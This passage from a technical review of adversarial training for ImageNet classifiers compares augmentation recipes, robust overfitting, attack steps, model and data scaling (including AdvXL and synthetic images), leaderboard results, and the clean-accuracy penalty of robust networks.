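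Heavy augmentation can also work without starting from trained weights. Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs. Rebuffi and colleagues trained ViT-B with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs, which allowed them to increase the learning rate more slowly.

Starting from a trained network does not always work well either. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, adversarially trained six normally trained networks on five smaller datasets with new classes. With a fixed attack radius of 4/255, the networks took many epochs to begin learning the new task, and longer delays went with lower final accuracy. Starting with no attack and then increasing the radius helped. On a dataset of car models, it raised Swin's clean accuracy from 60.2% to 84.7% and its robust accuracy from 29.7% to 43.2%.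 On dog breeds, it raised clean accuracy by 10.8 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points. Singh and colleagues may have avoided the delay because their networks had already learned the classes.

### Two recipes that disagree

Debenedetti and colleagues recommended light augmentation, whereas Singh and colleagues recommended heavy augmentation. The light recipe raised the robust accuracy of XCiT-S by 13.1 points, of which 9.4 came from the change of augmentation, 3.0 from ten times stronger weight decay and 0.7 from gradually increasing the attack radius. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already uses so much of a network's capacity that heavy augmentation takes up more without improving generalisation.

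The two results are compatible because Debenedetti and colleagues started from random weights. Even when training started from trained weights, heavy augmentation didn't improve ViT-S in 50 epochs, though it added 5.3 points to ConvNeXt-T. Singh and colleagues think that ViTs need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation. Their 300-epoch result for ViT-S fits this explanation but doesn't test it, since they didn't also train ViT-S for 300 epochs with light augmentation.

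Weight decay also has to suit the rest of the recipe. When Singh and colleagues tried their own recipe with the strong weight decay that had helped XCiT-S, ConvNeXt-T fell from 47.5% to 27.5% and ViT-S from 44.0% to 37.2%.

More data in the normal training stage did not help. When Singh and colleagues started from weights that had first been trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, robust accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. Mo and colleagues also found no benefit on CIFAR-10.

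### Longer training: a gain and a loss

Singh and colleagues trained six small networks for 300 epochs as well as for 50. The longer training raised robust accuracy by 2.0 to 5.7 points and clean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.5 points in all six. In earlier work by Xie and colleagues, doubling the training of a ReLU ResNet-50 raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

One possible reason for the loss is robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. After a certain point in training, a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting them on new images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the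 same period.

The ResNet-50 follows this pattern. Its clean accuracy rose and its training loss fell from 2.71 to 2.62, while its robust accuracy dropped. But at a loss of 2.62, the network typically gave the correct label of an attacked training image a probability of only about 7%, so it was far from memorising the training set.

Another possible explanation is the one-step attack used in training. Like Kurakin and colleagues' network, the ResNet-50 may have learned to resist that attack but not stronger ones, which would lower its training loss without making it more robust. In the extreme case, called catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy under a stronger attack falls to almost zero. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images can distinguish this from robust overfitting, because it reveals only catastrophic overfitting. Xie and colleagues did not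 include this check in their experiment with longer training.

Rice and colleagues also reported robust overfitting on ImageNet. They continued training a released ResNet-50 at a low learning rate, with a five-step attack of radius 4/255. Robust accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3%, then fell, averaging 14.5% over the last five epochs. This shows that too much training can severely reduce robust accuracy on ImageNet, but it is a poor test of a longer schedule planned from the start, because they did not know how long the network had already trained. Clean accuracy also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5%, which did not happen on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of nearly nine points over those five epochs, so training may have become unstable in addition to the overfitting.

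### What could explain the conflict

Xie and colleagues blamed ReLU's poor gradients, but they lengthened only the ReLU run, so the experiment can't show whether a smooth activation would have prevented the loss. Mo and colleagues' results suggest that a smooth activation and starting from trained weights are not enough to make longer training help. Their ViT-B and Swin-B had both and were trained against a ten-step attack, yet going from 40 to 80 epochs brought no improvement and may have reduced robustness.

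Those networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at radius 8/255. Small datasets are easier to overfit, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is worse at large radii than at 2/255. These differences could explain why Singh and colleagues saw gains where Mo and colleagues did not. They can't explain why the ResNet-50 got worse, because Xie and colleagues also used ImageNet and a radius of 4/255.

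Heavy augmentation, which makes the training images harder to memorise, is the most plausible remaining explanation. Singh and colleagues used it in their long runs, but Xie and colleagues and Mo and colleagues did not. Evidence from CIFAR-10 only partly supports this explanation. Rice and colleagues found that blending images or masking parts of them reduced robust overfitting, but neither method alone did better than stopping training early.

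Singh and colleagues in effect stopped early too, since they kept the saved version of each network that was most robust on 4,000 separate images. Xie and colleagues reported the final network. Choosing the best version can hide a late decline in robustness, but it can't by itself explain why the best version from 300 epochs of training beat the best from 50.

The two experiments also differ in architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of attack steps, so we can't attribute their different results to a single cause. Longer training clearly helps within Singh and colleagues' recipe. The ResNet-50 result is a reason for caution about one-step training with ReLU and light augmentation, but it doesn't show that long schedules fail on ImageNet in general.

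### One, two and three attack steps

The next table lists Singh and colleagues' main runs with ConvNeXts that have convolutional stems. Normal epochs include the attack steps, as before. Relative compute also accounts for the FLOPs each network needs per image, and is set to 1 for the 50-epoch, two-step run of ConvNeXt-T.

| Network | Epochs (attack steps) | Normal epochs | Relative compute | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
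|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 (1) | 100 | 0.7 | 71.0 | 46.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 (2) | 150 | 1 | 69.1 | 47.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 (2) | 900 | 6 | 72.7 | 49.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 (3) | 1,200 | 8 | 72.7 | 50.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 (2) | 150 | 1.9 | 74.1 | 52.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 50 (2) | 150 | 3.5 | 75.3 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 (2) | 750 | 17 | 75.9 | 56.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 (3) | 1,000 | 23 | 75.2 | 56.3 |

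A second attack step raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.9. A third step added 0.7 points of robust accuracy in the long training run and 0.1 in ConvNeXt-B, and both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

Strengthening the attack without adding steps had almost the same effect as adding a second step. Auto-PGD, which Singh and colleagues normally used for training, raised the robust accuracy of the patch-stem ConvNeXt-T from 45.4% to 46.5% compared with two steps of ordinary PGD, but lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 71.0%. A stronger training attack therefore mostly trades clean accuracy for robustness, whereas starting from a trained model and training for longer improved both.

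A second attack step matters much more when one-step training is going wrong, as it was for XCiT-L, which gained 3.8 points. When trained with one step, XCiT-L was more robust than the smaller XCiT-M against ten-step PGD (52.2% vs. 51.5%) but less robust against the stronger Auto-PGD (46.1% vs. 47.6%). This suggests that the larger network had partly adapted to weak attacks.

No two runs in the table use different numbers of attack steps at equal compute. Longer training also raises robustness, so one step with more epochs might do as well as two.

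### A longer schedule or a larger network

The table suggests that using extra compute to train a larger network improves robustness more than using it to train for longer. ConvNeXt-S trained for 50 epochs used about a third of the compute of ConvNeXt-T trained for 300, and was about 3 points more robust and 1.4 points more accurate on clean images. ConvNeXt-B trained for 50 epochs used less than 60% of the compute of the 300-epoch ConvNeXt-T run and was 4.9 points more robust.

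These totals leave out normal training, which also takes more compute for a larger network. Singh and colleagues took most of the starting weights from public models, then trained the versions with new stems normally for another 100 epochs, or 50 for the larger networks. If the public weights took 300 epochs to train, a common schedule for modern designs, ConvNeXt-S still needs about a quarter less compute overall than the long ConvNeXt-T run, and ConvNeXt-B needs about a third more.

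Singh and colleagues' comparison with Debenedetti and colleagues also leaves out the normal training that produced the starting weights. They report that their patch-stem ConvNeXt-T was 2.1 points more robust with the equivalent of 150 normal epochs than Debenedetti and colleagues' was with 220. Including the 300 epochs of normal training would bring Singh and colleagues' total to 450. Their recipe takes less compute for someone who can download the starting weights, but not necessarily overall.

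### Cheaper schedules

One-step training is the usual way to save compute, but it can remove the robustness benefit of a larger network. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, trained transformers of several sizes for 300 epochs with one attack step. At 4/255, ViT-Tiny reached 31.2% accuracy against 100-step PGD, ViT-S 33.8% and ViT-B 33.4%, although ViT-B has about 17 times as many parameters as ViT-Tiny. In two other transformer families, the largest network was less robust than a smaller one. Some repeated runs of the same training fell to zero accuracy.

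ViT-B did far better with Singh and colleagues' recipe than in the one-step run, despite less adversarial training. It reached 50.0% accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack after the equivalent of 150 normal epochs, compared with 600 for the one-step run. Even if pretraining the initial weights took another 300, the total would still be lower.

To speed up training, Wu, Gu and colleagues dropped the 10% of remaining tokens that received the least attention at each layer. In a 12-layer ViT-B, this cuts compute by more than 40%. Training took 56 hours instead of 86, and robust accuracy rose to 34.8%, perhaps because dropping tokens also made training more stable. The smaller ViTs kept nearly all their robustness.

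One-step training can collapse in convolutional networks too. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) started from a normally trained ResNet-50 and trained it adversarially on ImageNet for 15 epochs, equivalent in compute to 30 normal epochs. When training used a plain one-step attack of radius 6/255, robust accuracy fell to 0.08%, so starting from trained weights doesn't prevent the collapse.

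Small transformers may be less prone to collapse. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small ViT trained on CIFAR-10 with a plain one-step attack did not collapse at 8/255 or 12/255. Together with the ImageNet results for larger transformers, this suggests that the risk rises with model size, though the datasets and recipes differ.

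Recent work also tries to get more from short schedules by changing the training method. *S2O* (2026) uses statistics of the network's weights to improve adversarial training. With 40 epochs of training that started from normally trained weights, it raised robust accuracy on Imagenette by 2.2 points for ViT-B and 3.4 for DeiT-S. These gains are about as large as those from Singh and colleagues' sixfold longer schedule, but it is unknown whether they carry over to full ImageNet.

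### Higher resolution at test time

The benefit of larger test images for Singh and colleagues' networks varies with the attack radius. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem at different image sizes.

| Attack radius | 224 pixels | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
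| 6/255 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Normally trained networks also benefit from larger test images. Random cropping during training enlarges parts of each photograph, so objects tend to look bigger in training than in testing, and a higher test resolution offsets some of the difference. But larger images also give the attacker more values to change, 31% more at 256 pixels and 65% more at 288 than at 224.

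Higher resolution helps robust accuracy less as the attack radius grows. Going from 224 to 288 pixels raises clean accuracy by 1.8 points. At a radius of 4/255, the attack lowers accuracy by 0.7 points more than it did at 224 pixels, so robust accuracy rises by 1.1. At 8/255, the attack lowers accuracy by 2.4 points more, so robust accuracy falls by 0.6. Increasing the resolution only to 256 pixels still raises robust accuracy slightly at 8/255.

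For ConvNeXt-T, testing at 288 pixels raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points, nearly twice the gain from a third attack step. This uses extra compute at inference instead of in training, about 65% more for every image the network classifies.

### Fine-tuning to radius 8/255

A network that resists attacks at 4/255 needs little further training to resist them at 8/255. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three of their networks at 8/255 for 25 epochs, equivalent to 75 normal epochs. Debenedetti and colleagues trained their XCiTs at 8/255 from random weights. The table compares the two groups' models at 8/255.

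| Network | Training at 8/255 | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | From random weights | 63.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | Fine-tuned | 67.5 | 28.2 |
| XCiT-L | From random weights | 69.2 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | Fine-tuned | 68.6 | 29.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Fine-tuned | 71.7 | 33.2 |

The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-T had slightly higher robust accuracy than XCiT-L, which has more than three times as many parameters. Fine-tuning doesn't explain the whole difference, because the networks also differ in design and earlier training. ConvNeXt-B trained for 250 epochs at 4/255 had 30.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than XCiT-L, without any training at the larger radius. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B, which started from the 50-epoch version, had only 2.8 points more robust accuracy than the 250-epoch model and 4.2 points less clean accuracy.

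## The case for scaling data with the model: billion-parameter networks and web or synthetic images

Almost all the ImageNet networks compared so far, whatever their size, were adversarially trained on the same 1.28 million images. A 200-epoch run shows each image 200 times, and a very large network may have little left to learn from another pass. If so, extra parameters will make a network much more robust only if it also trains on new images.

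Most of the evidence for this view comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues adversarially trained vision transformers with up to a billion parameters on datasets of up to 1.3 billion images. Earlier robust ImageNet models had at most about 200 million parameters. Ordinary adversarial training would have taken far too much compute at this scale, so they designed a less compute-intensive procedure called AdvXL.

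### Small images and weak attacks first

AdvXL first pre-trains the network on images of 112 by 112 pixels, altered by a single attack step. It then fine-tunes the network for a shorter period on images of 224 by 224 pixels, using three attack steps.

Each time an image is processed, pre-training takes about an eighth as much compute as fine-tuning, because it uses smaller images and fewer attack steps. ViT-B turns a 224-pixel image into 196 tokens but a 112-pixel image into only 49, so each pass through the network takes about a quarter of the compute. Using one attack step instead of three also halves the number of passes.

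Wang and colleagues compared shrinking the images with hiding some patches. They pre-trained ViT-B on ImageNet-1k for 200 epochs and fine-tuned it for 20. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Images in pre-training | Pre-training compute | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, complete | 1 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
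| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |
| 224 pixels, one block with a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| 224 pixels, a random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 |

Shrinking the images worked best, presumably because a small image still shows the whole scene. Shrinking them to 112 pixels lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points and reduced pre-training compute by three-quarters.

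Stronger attacks in pre-training brought no benefit. Using three attack steps instead of one doubled the pre-training compute, left robust accuracy after fine-tuning at 52.5%, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. In fine-tuning, going from one step to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

Without fine-tuning, the network pre-trained at 112 pixels had only 39.3% robust accuracy, 13.2 points less than with it. When Wang and colleagues used the same extra compute for longer pre-training instead, the results were much worse.

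### Captions in place of labels

ImageNet's labels come from a fixed list of classes, but images collected from the web usually have only a caption. AdvXL learns from captions using the text half of CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors and places matching pairs close together. The text encoder turns each caption into a vector *v*, and the network in training turns each image into a vector *u* of the same length. For a batch of *n* pairs, the loss is

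$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

where τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between good and poor matches. The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image *i* from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption *i*. The loss is low when both are high.

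Adversarial training works as before with this loss. The attack changes the pixels to raise the loss, which pushes a picture of a fox away from its own caption and towards the captions of other images. The network then learns to move the altered picture back towards its own caption. The text encoder stays frozen, so the captions give the network fixed targets.

### Varying size, data and training length

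Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, which have roughly 90, 300 and 630 million parameters, on four collections of images. ImageNet-21k has about 13 million labelled images and includes ImageNet-1k. LAION-400M has 400 million captioned web images, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion, filtered from a pool of 12.8 billion.

Samples in the table are images shown to the network during pre-training, counting repeats, so 256 million samples of ImageNet-1k equal 200 epochs. Every network was also fine-tuned at 224 pixels on 38.4 million samples, equal to 30 epochs of ImageNet-1k. Robust accuracy is again accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

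| Network | Largest dataset | Samples (millions) | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 256 | 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.0 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-1k | 256 | 1.7 | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-1k | 256 | 5.7 | 76.7 | 54.8 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 256 | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 789 | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21k | 789 | 6.3 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
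| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2,560 | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5,120 | 26.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

More varied data helped even without longer training. Training ViT-L on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k for the same number of samples raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.1. Tripling the number of samples then added 1.4 and 2.2 points, respectively.

Singh and colleagues had found no benefit from ImageNet-21k when they used it only for normal training before adversarial training. The extra images may therefore improve robustness only if they are also used in adversarial training, but Wang and colleagues' networks were also much larger, which could explain the difference.

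The case for scaling data with model size rests mainly on results from ViT-H. When trained on ImageNet-1k, it was 0.2 points less robust than ViT-L despite using more than three times the compute, but when trained on ImageNet-21k, it was 2.2 points more robust. Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger model needs a larger training set to reach its potential, and compare this to findings for language models.

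However, the two comparisons differ in training length as well as data. Both networks saw 256 million samples on ImageNet-1k but 789 million on ImageNet-21k, so ViT-H may have needed longer training rather than new images. The table has no run of ViT-H on ImageNet-1k with 789 million samples, which would separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues did train ViT-L for longer on ImageNet-1k and saw diminishing gains, which favours the data explanation.

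On ImageNet-1k, ViT-H was no more robust than ViT-L, but its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. ViT-H was also pre-trained with two attack steps instead of one. That probably doesn't explain why it was no more robust, because in the experiments with ViT-B, the second step lowered clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness.

Other networks have kept improving with size when trained on ImageNet-1k alone. On the RobustBench images, Liu and colleagues' Swin-L beat their Swin-B by 3.4 points, and their ConvNeXt-L beat their ConvNeXt-B by 2.7. The L versions have just over twice as many parameters. For these designs, ImageNet-1k seems to become too small only above 200 million parameters, if it does at all.

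AdvXL's low-compute recipe may also yield less robustness from ImageNet-1k than one that uses more compute. Its ViT-L reached 55.0% under PGD, while Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B reached 55.8% under the stronger AutoAttack with less than a third of the parameters. ViT-H might therefore have gained more on ImageNet-1k with full-resolution training throughout.

Even with these reservations, adding data improved robustness much more than adding parameters. On ImageNet-1k, going from ViT-B to ViT-H took about eleven times the compute and added 1.8 points of robust accuracy. Training ViT-H on DataComp-1B instead of ImageNet-1k, with 20 times as many samples, took less than five times the compute and added 13.4 points. ViT-L with long training on ImageNet-21k was also 3.5 points more robust than the larger ViT-H on ImageNet-1k and used 40% less compute.

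At web scale, the comparison does not separate the effect of new images from that of longer training. The DataComp run used each image about four times, and it had both far more images and far more updates than the ImageNet-1k run. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation at 5.12 billion samples.

These results don't seem to support Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, under which adding images should make a shortage of parameters worse. But the law may not apply here, because a network trained on each web image and its caption only four times may never fit them as closely as the law assumes.

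### Vision transformers overtake ConvNeXt

With the AdvXL recipe, the better architecture depended on the scale of training. On ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% robust accuracy, compared with 53.0% for ViT-B. After training on LAION-400M, ViT-L reached 62.2%, compared with 58.5% for ConvNeXt-L, and its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

Size and data changed together in this comparison, so either could explain the reversal. Small training images may also suit ViT better, because a 112-pixel image leaves ConvNeXt's last stage with a grid of only about 3 by 3 positions. Similarly, Wang and colleagues could not train Swin properly because its 7-by-7 attention windows were larger than the whole grid in the last stage.

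### From ViT-H to a billion parameters

For their final models, Wang and colleagues trained ViT-H and the larger ViT-g on DataComp-1B with a third stage at still higher resolution:

1. 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, with two attack steps.
2. 38.4 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels, with three attack steps.
3. 6.4 million samples at 336 by 336 pixels, with three attack steps.

Both networks use patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image has 36 tokens in the first stage, 256 in the second and 576 in the third. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens times the number of passes, the two high-resolution stages take about 9% of the total.

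Wang and colleagues estimate that training on all 5.12 billion samples at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much compute as AdvXL. The same count of tokens and passes gives this figure if full resolution means 336 pixels. At 224 pixels, the resolution of most robust ImageNet models, it would have taken closer to nine times as much.

The next table compares these two models with the best earlier ones under AutoAttack on the RobustBench images. None of the networks was trained against the l2 (radius 2) or l1 (radius 75) attacks.

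| Network | Parameters (millions) | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | Clean (%) | l-infinity (%) | l2 (%) | l1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 197 | 4.0 | 78.9 | 59.6 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 198 | 1.8, plus normal training | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| The same, tested at 336 pixels | 198 | 1.8, plus normal training | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| ViT-H, AdvXL | about 630 | 39.6 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
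| ViT-g, AdvXL | 1,013 | 63.4 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

ViT-g's robust accuracy was 11.4 points higher than that of Swin-L, the previous best. ViT-g had five times the parameters, trained on about a thousand times as many images and used about 16 times the compute. Higher resolution probably accounts for a little of the gain, since testing ConvNeXt-L at 336 pixels instead of 224 raised its robust accuracy by 1.7 points. ViT-g's clean accuracy was also 5.0 points higher than Swin-L's, though a normally trained network would also benefit from so much data.

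The improvement over the best earlier results was even larger on attacks not used in training, at 14.2 points for l2 and 12.9 for l1. ViT-g was almost as accurate under the l2 attack as under the l-infinity attack, whereas ConvNeXt-L, tested at 224 pixels, was more than ten points less accurate under l2. The trade-off between robustness to trained and unseen attacks seen in comparisons of small architectures is therefore much weaker in these models.

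Only the step from ViT-H to ViT-g compares model sizes on web-scale data with the same images and schedule. The larger model gained 1.2 points of robust accuracy, or about 60 of the 5,000 test images, and no clean accuracy. Its accuracy on the unseen attacks rose by 0.6 and 0.7 points. ViT-g's robust accuracy is 11.4 points higher than Swin-L's, while ViT-H's is 10.2 points higher.

The larger ViT-g is relative to ViT-H, the more disappointing this gain is. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* lists ViT-H with 304 million parameters, which would make ViT-g more than three times its size, but 304 million is the usual size of ViT-L. A standard ViT-H has about 632 million, which fits the compute figures better because ViT-g took 1.6 times as much compute on the same schedule. Using 632 million, the gain is a little under two points per doubling of parameters, compared with about 2.3 points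 between Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L.

The small gain doesn't establish a limit on model size either. If data must grow with the model, ViT-g needed more data than ViT-H, but both had the same amount. A single pair of runs can't show whether ViT-g was short of data or its extra parameters were of little use.

### Generated images at ImageNet scale

Images from a generative model are the main alternative to web images. Many generators can produce an image of a requested class, so the images can come with labels, and a generator can make any number of them. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has relied on them for years, but they have been slower to help on ImageNet.

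*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scaled up both the synthetic data and the model on ImageNet and reached 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This is the highest of the leading ImageNet results, although its half-point lead over ViT-g is smaller than the sampling error on 5,000 images. Synthetic data can therefore support about the same robustness as a billion captioned web images.

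Wu, Huang and colleagues saw the loss oscillate during training, which led to adversarial overfitting, and they developed training strategies to reduce it. Rice and colleagues had found robust overfitting in networks trained on the same real images many times. Finding it with large-scale synthetic data too suggests that adding images does not by itself prevent overfitting during long training. Wu, Huang and colleagues credit both synthetic data and model scaling for their result, but the final accuracy alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

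The effect of adding images is easier to see when model size is fixed. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) generated 4 million ImageNet-style images with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. They trained ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B with and without these images. Both networks started from DINOv3, a family of models that had learned general image features without labels.

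Huang and colleagues also tested representation alignment, another way to use a diffusion model. While removing noise, a diffusion model forms internal features that describe the image. They recorded these features from a frozen diffusion model given a slightly noisy copy of each training image. The classifier received the adversarial version of the same image, and an extra loss term encouraged its features, after passing through a small additional network, to point in the same direction as the recorded ones. The diffusion model is not needed after training, so classifying an image takes no extra compute.

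| Training | ConvNeXt-B, clean (%) | ConvNeXt-B, robust (%) | ViT-B, clean (%) | ViT-B, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 71.9 | 49.4 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| + alignment | 74.5 | 51.8 | 76.2 | 53.0 |
| + 4 million synthetic images | 74.4 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 54.9 |
| + both | 76.3 | 56.4 | 76.9 | 55.5 |

The synthetic images raised AutoAttack accuracy by 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B with no increase in model size, and clean accuracy also rose. This supports the claim that a lack of data limits robust networks, and shows that it already limits models with about 90 million parameters.

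But a better training recipe can make up for some of the missing data. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B with the usual patch stem for 50 epochs on ImageNet-1k alone and reached 54.3%, the same as Huang and colleagues reached with 4 million extra synthetic images. Huang and colleagues started from a weaker baseline, so the synthetic images might add less to Singh and colleagues' recipe.

The low starting point also suggests that good features from normal training cannot replace adversarial training on more data. DINOv3 was trained on a very large image collection, yet ConvNeXt-B was less robust when it started from DINOv3 than when Singh and colleagues started it from ordinary ImageNet weights. The rest of the training also differed, so this comparison is weaker evidence than their direct test with ImageNet-21k.

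Synthetic images did not reliably help against unseen attacks, unlike the web images in AdvXL. They raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under the l2 attack from 40.0% to 43.5% but lowered ViT-B's from 53.3% to 50.8%. Adding alignment brought ConvNeXt-B to 47.6% and ViT-B to 55.8%. Synthetic images may have helped less because they vary less than web photographs, but the two experiments also differ enormously in scale.

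### How synthetic images help

*Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* reports that, in normal training, earlier ImageNet classifiers began to get worse once synthetic images outnumbered real ones. Huang and colleagues used about three synthetic images for every real one in adversarial training, and both of their networks still improved. Adversarial training may tolerate imperfect images better because it needs so many more examples.

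Data quality still seems to matter. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) includes it in scaling laws for CIFAR-10, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises the 2024 result as showing that low-quality images limit the benefit of scale.

Huang and colleagues suspect, however, that realism is not the main reason synthetic images work. Other researchers had found such images easier to classify than real ones, which could push a network towards simpler features. To look for this effect, Huang and colleagues counted how many independent directions in a CIFAR-10 network's features were needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Synthetic data lowered the number from 14 to 11, while alignment alone raised it to 42. The two methods therefore change a network in different ways, which would explain why their gains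 on ImageNet are partly additive.

Some synthetic training images closely resemble test images, so some of the reported gains may come from this similarity rather than from a general ability to resist attacks. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that the test images that benefited most from synthetic data were the ones most similar to it. Training on only about 1% of the synthetic images, chosen for their similarity to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. A similar check on ImageNet would show whether the 71.54% result has the same problem.

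### The ImageNet leaderboard

The RobustBench leaderboard understates the best ImageNet results. When Bunzel analysed its 30 ImageNet models in 2026, none was newer than 2024, and the top entry, a modified Swin-L, had 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. ViT-g and the model from Wu, Huang and colleagues both have robust accuracy about nine points higher.

A few networks also account for a large share of the leaderboard's top entries. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models as of February 2025. Seven were either the B and L versions of Liu and colleagues' Swin and ConvNeXt models or modifications of the L versions. Progress on the leaderboard has therefore come partly from adjusting existing models of about 200 million parameters, and it gives little indication of what larger models could do.

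Even the 62.1% may be too high, because the leading Swin-L uses MeanSparse, an operation added after training that removes small variations in the network's features. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network with 75.3% robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack but only 73.1% under an attack that approximates MeanSparse when computing gradients. The same network without MeanSparse has 73.7%, so the apparent improvement disappeared once the attack accounted for it.

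## Whether the accuracy penalty itself shrinks: robust models beside their standard twins

Larger robust networks usually have higher clean accuracy, but determining whether the accuracy penalty shrinks requires comparing them with their standard twins. Few groups report this comparison at more than one model size.

The table lists pairs at radius 4/255 and excludes networks trained on web or synthetic images. "CS" again marks a convolutional stem. The last column compares how many mistakes the two networks in each pair make. If the standard twin misclassifies 20 images in 100 and the robust network 28, the penalty is 8 points and errors rise by 40%.

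| Source | Network | Standard twin, clean (%) | Adversarially trained, clean (%) | Penalty (points) | Increase in errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.8 | 69.7 | 7.1 | 31 |
| | EfficientNet-L1 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 1.9 | 12 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | XCiT-S | 80.4 | 72.3 | 8.0 | 41 |
| | XCiT-M | 81.7 | 74.0 | 7.7 | 42 |
| | XCiT-L | 82.7 | 73.8 | 8.9 | 51 |
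| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 66.1 | 9.8 | 41 |
| | ResNet-101 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 6.9 | 30 |
| | ResNet-152 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 5.8 | 27 |
| | ConvNeXt-S | 83.2 | 76.1 | 7.1 | 42 |
| | ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 77.1 | 6.7 | 41 |
| | ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 | 78.1 | 6.2 | 39 |
| | ViT-S | 74.4 | 70.2 | 4.2 | 16 |
| | ViT-B | 75.8 | 73.4 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T, CS | 80.9 | 72.7 | 8.2 | 43 |
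| | ConvNeXt-B, CS | 82.6 | 75.9 | 6.7 | 39 |
| | ViT-S, CS | about 79.3 | 72.6 | about 6.7 | 32 |
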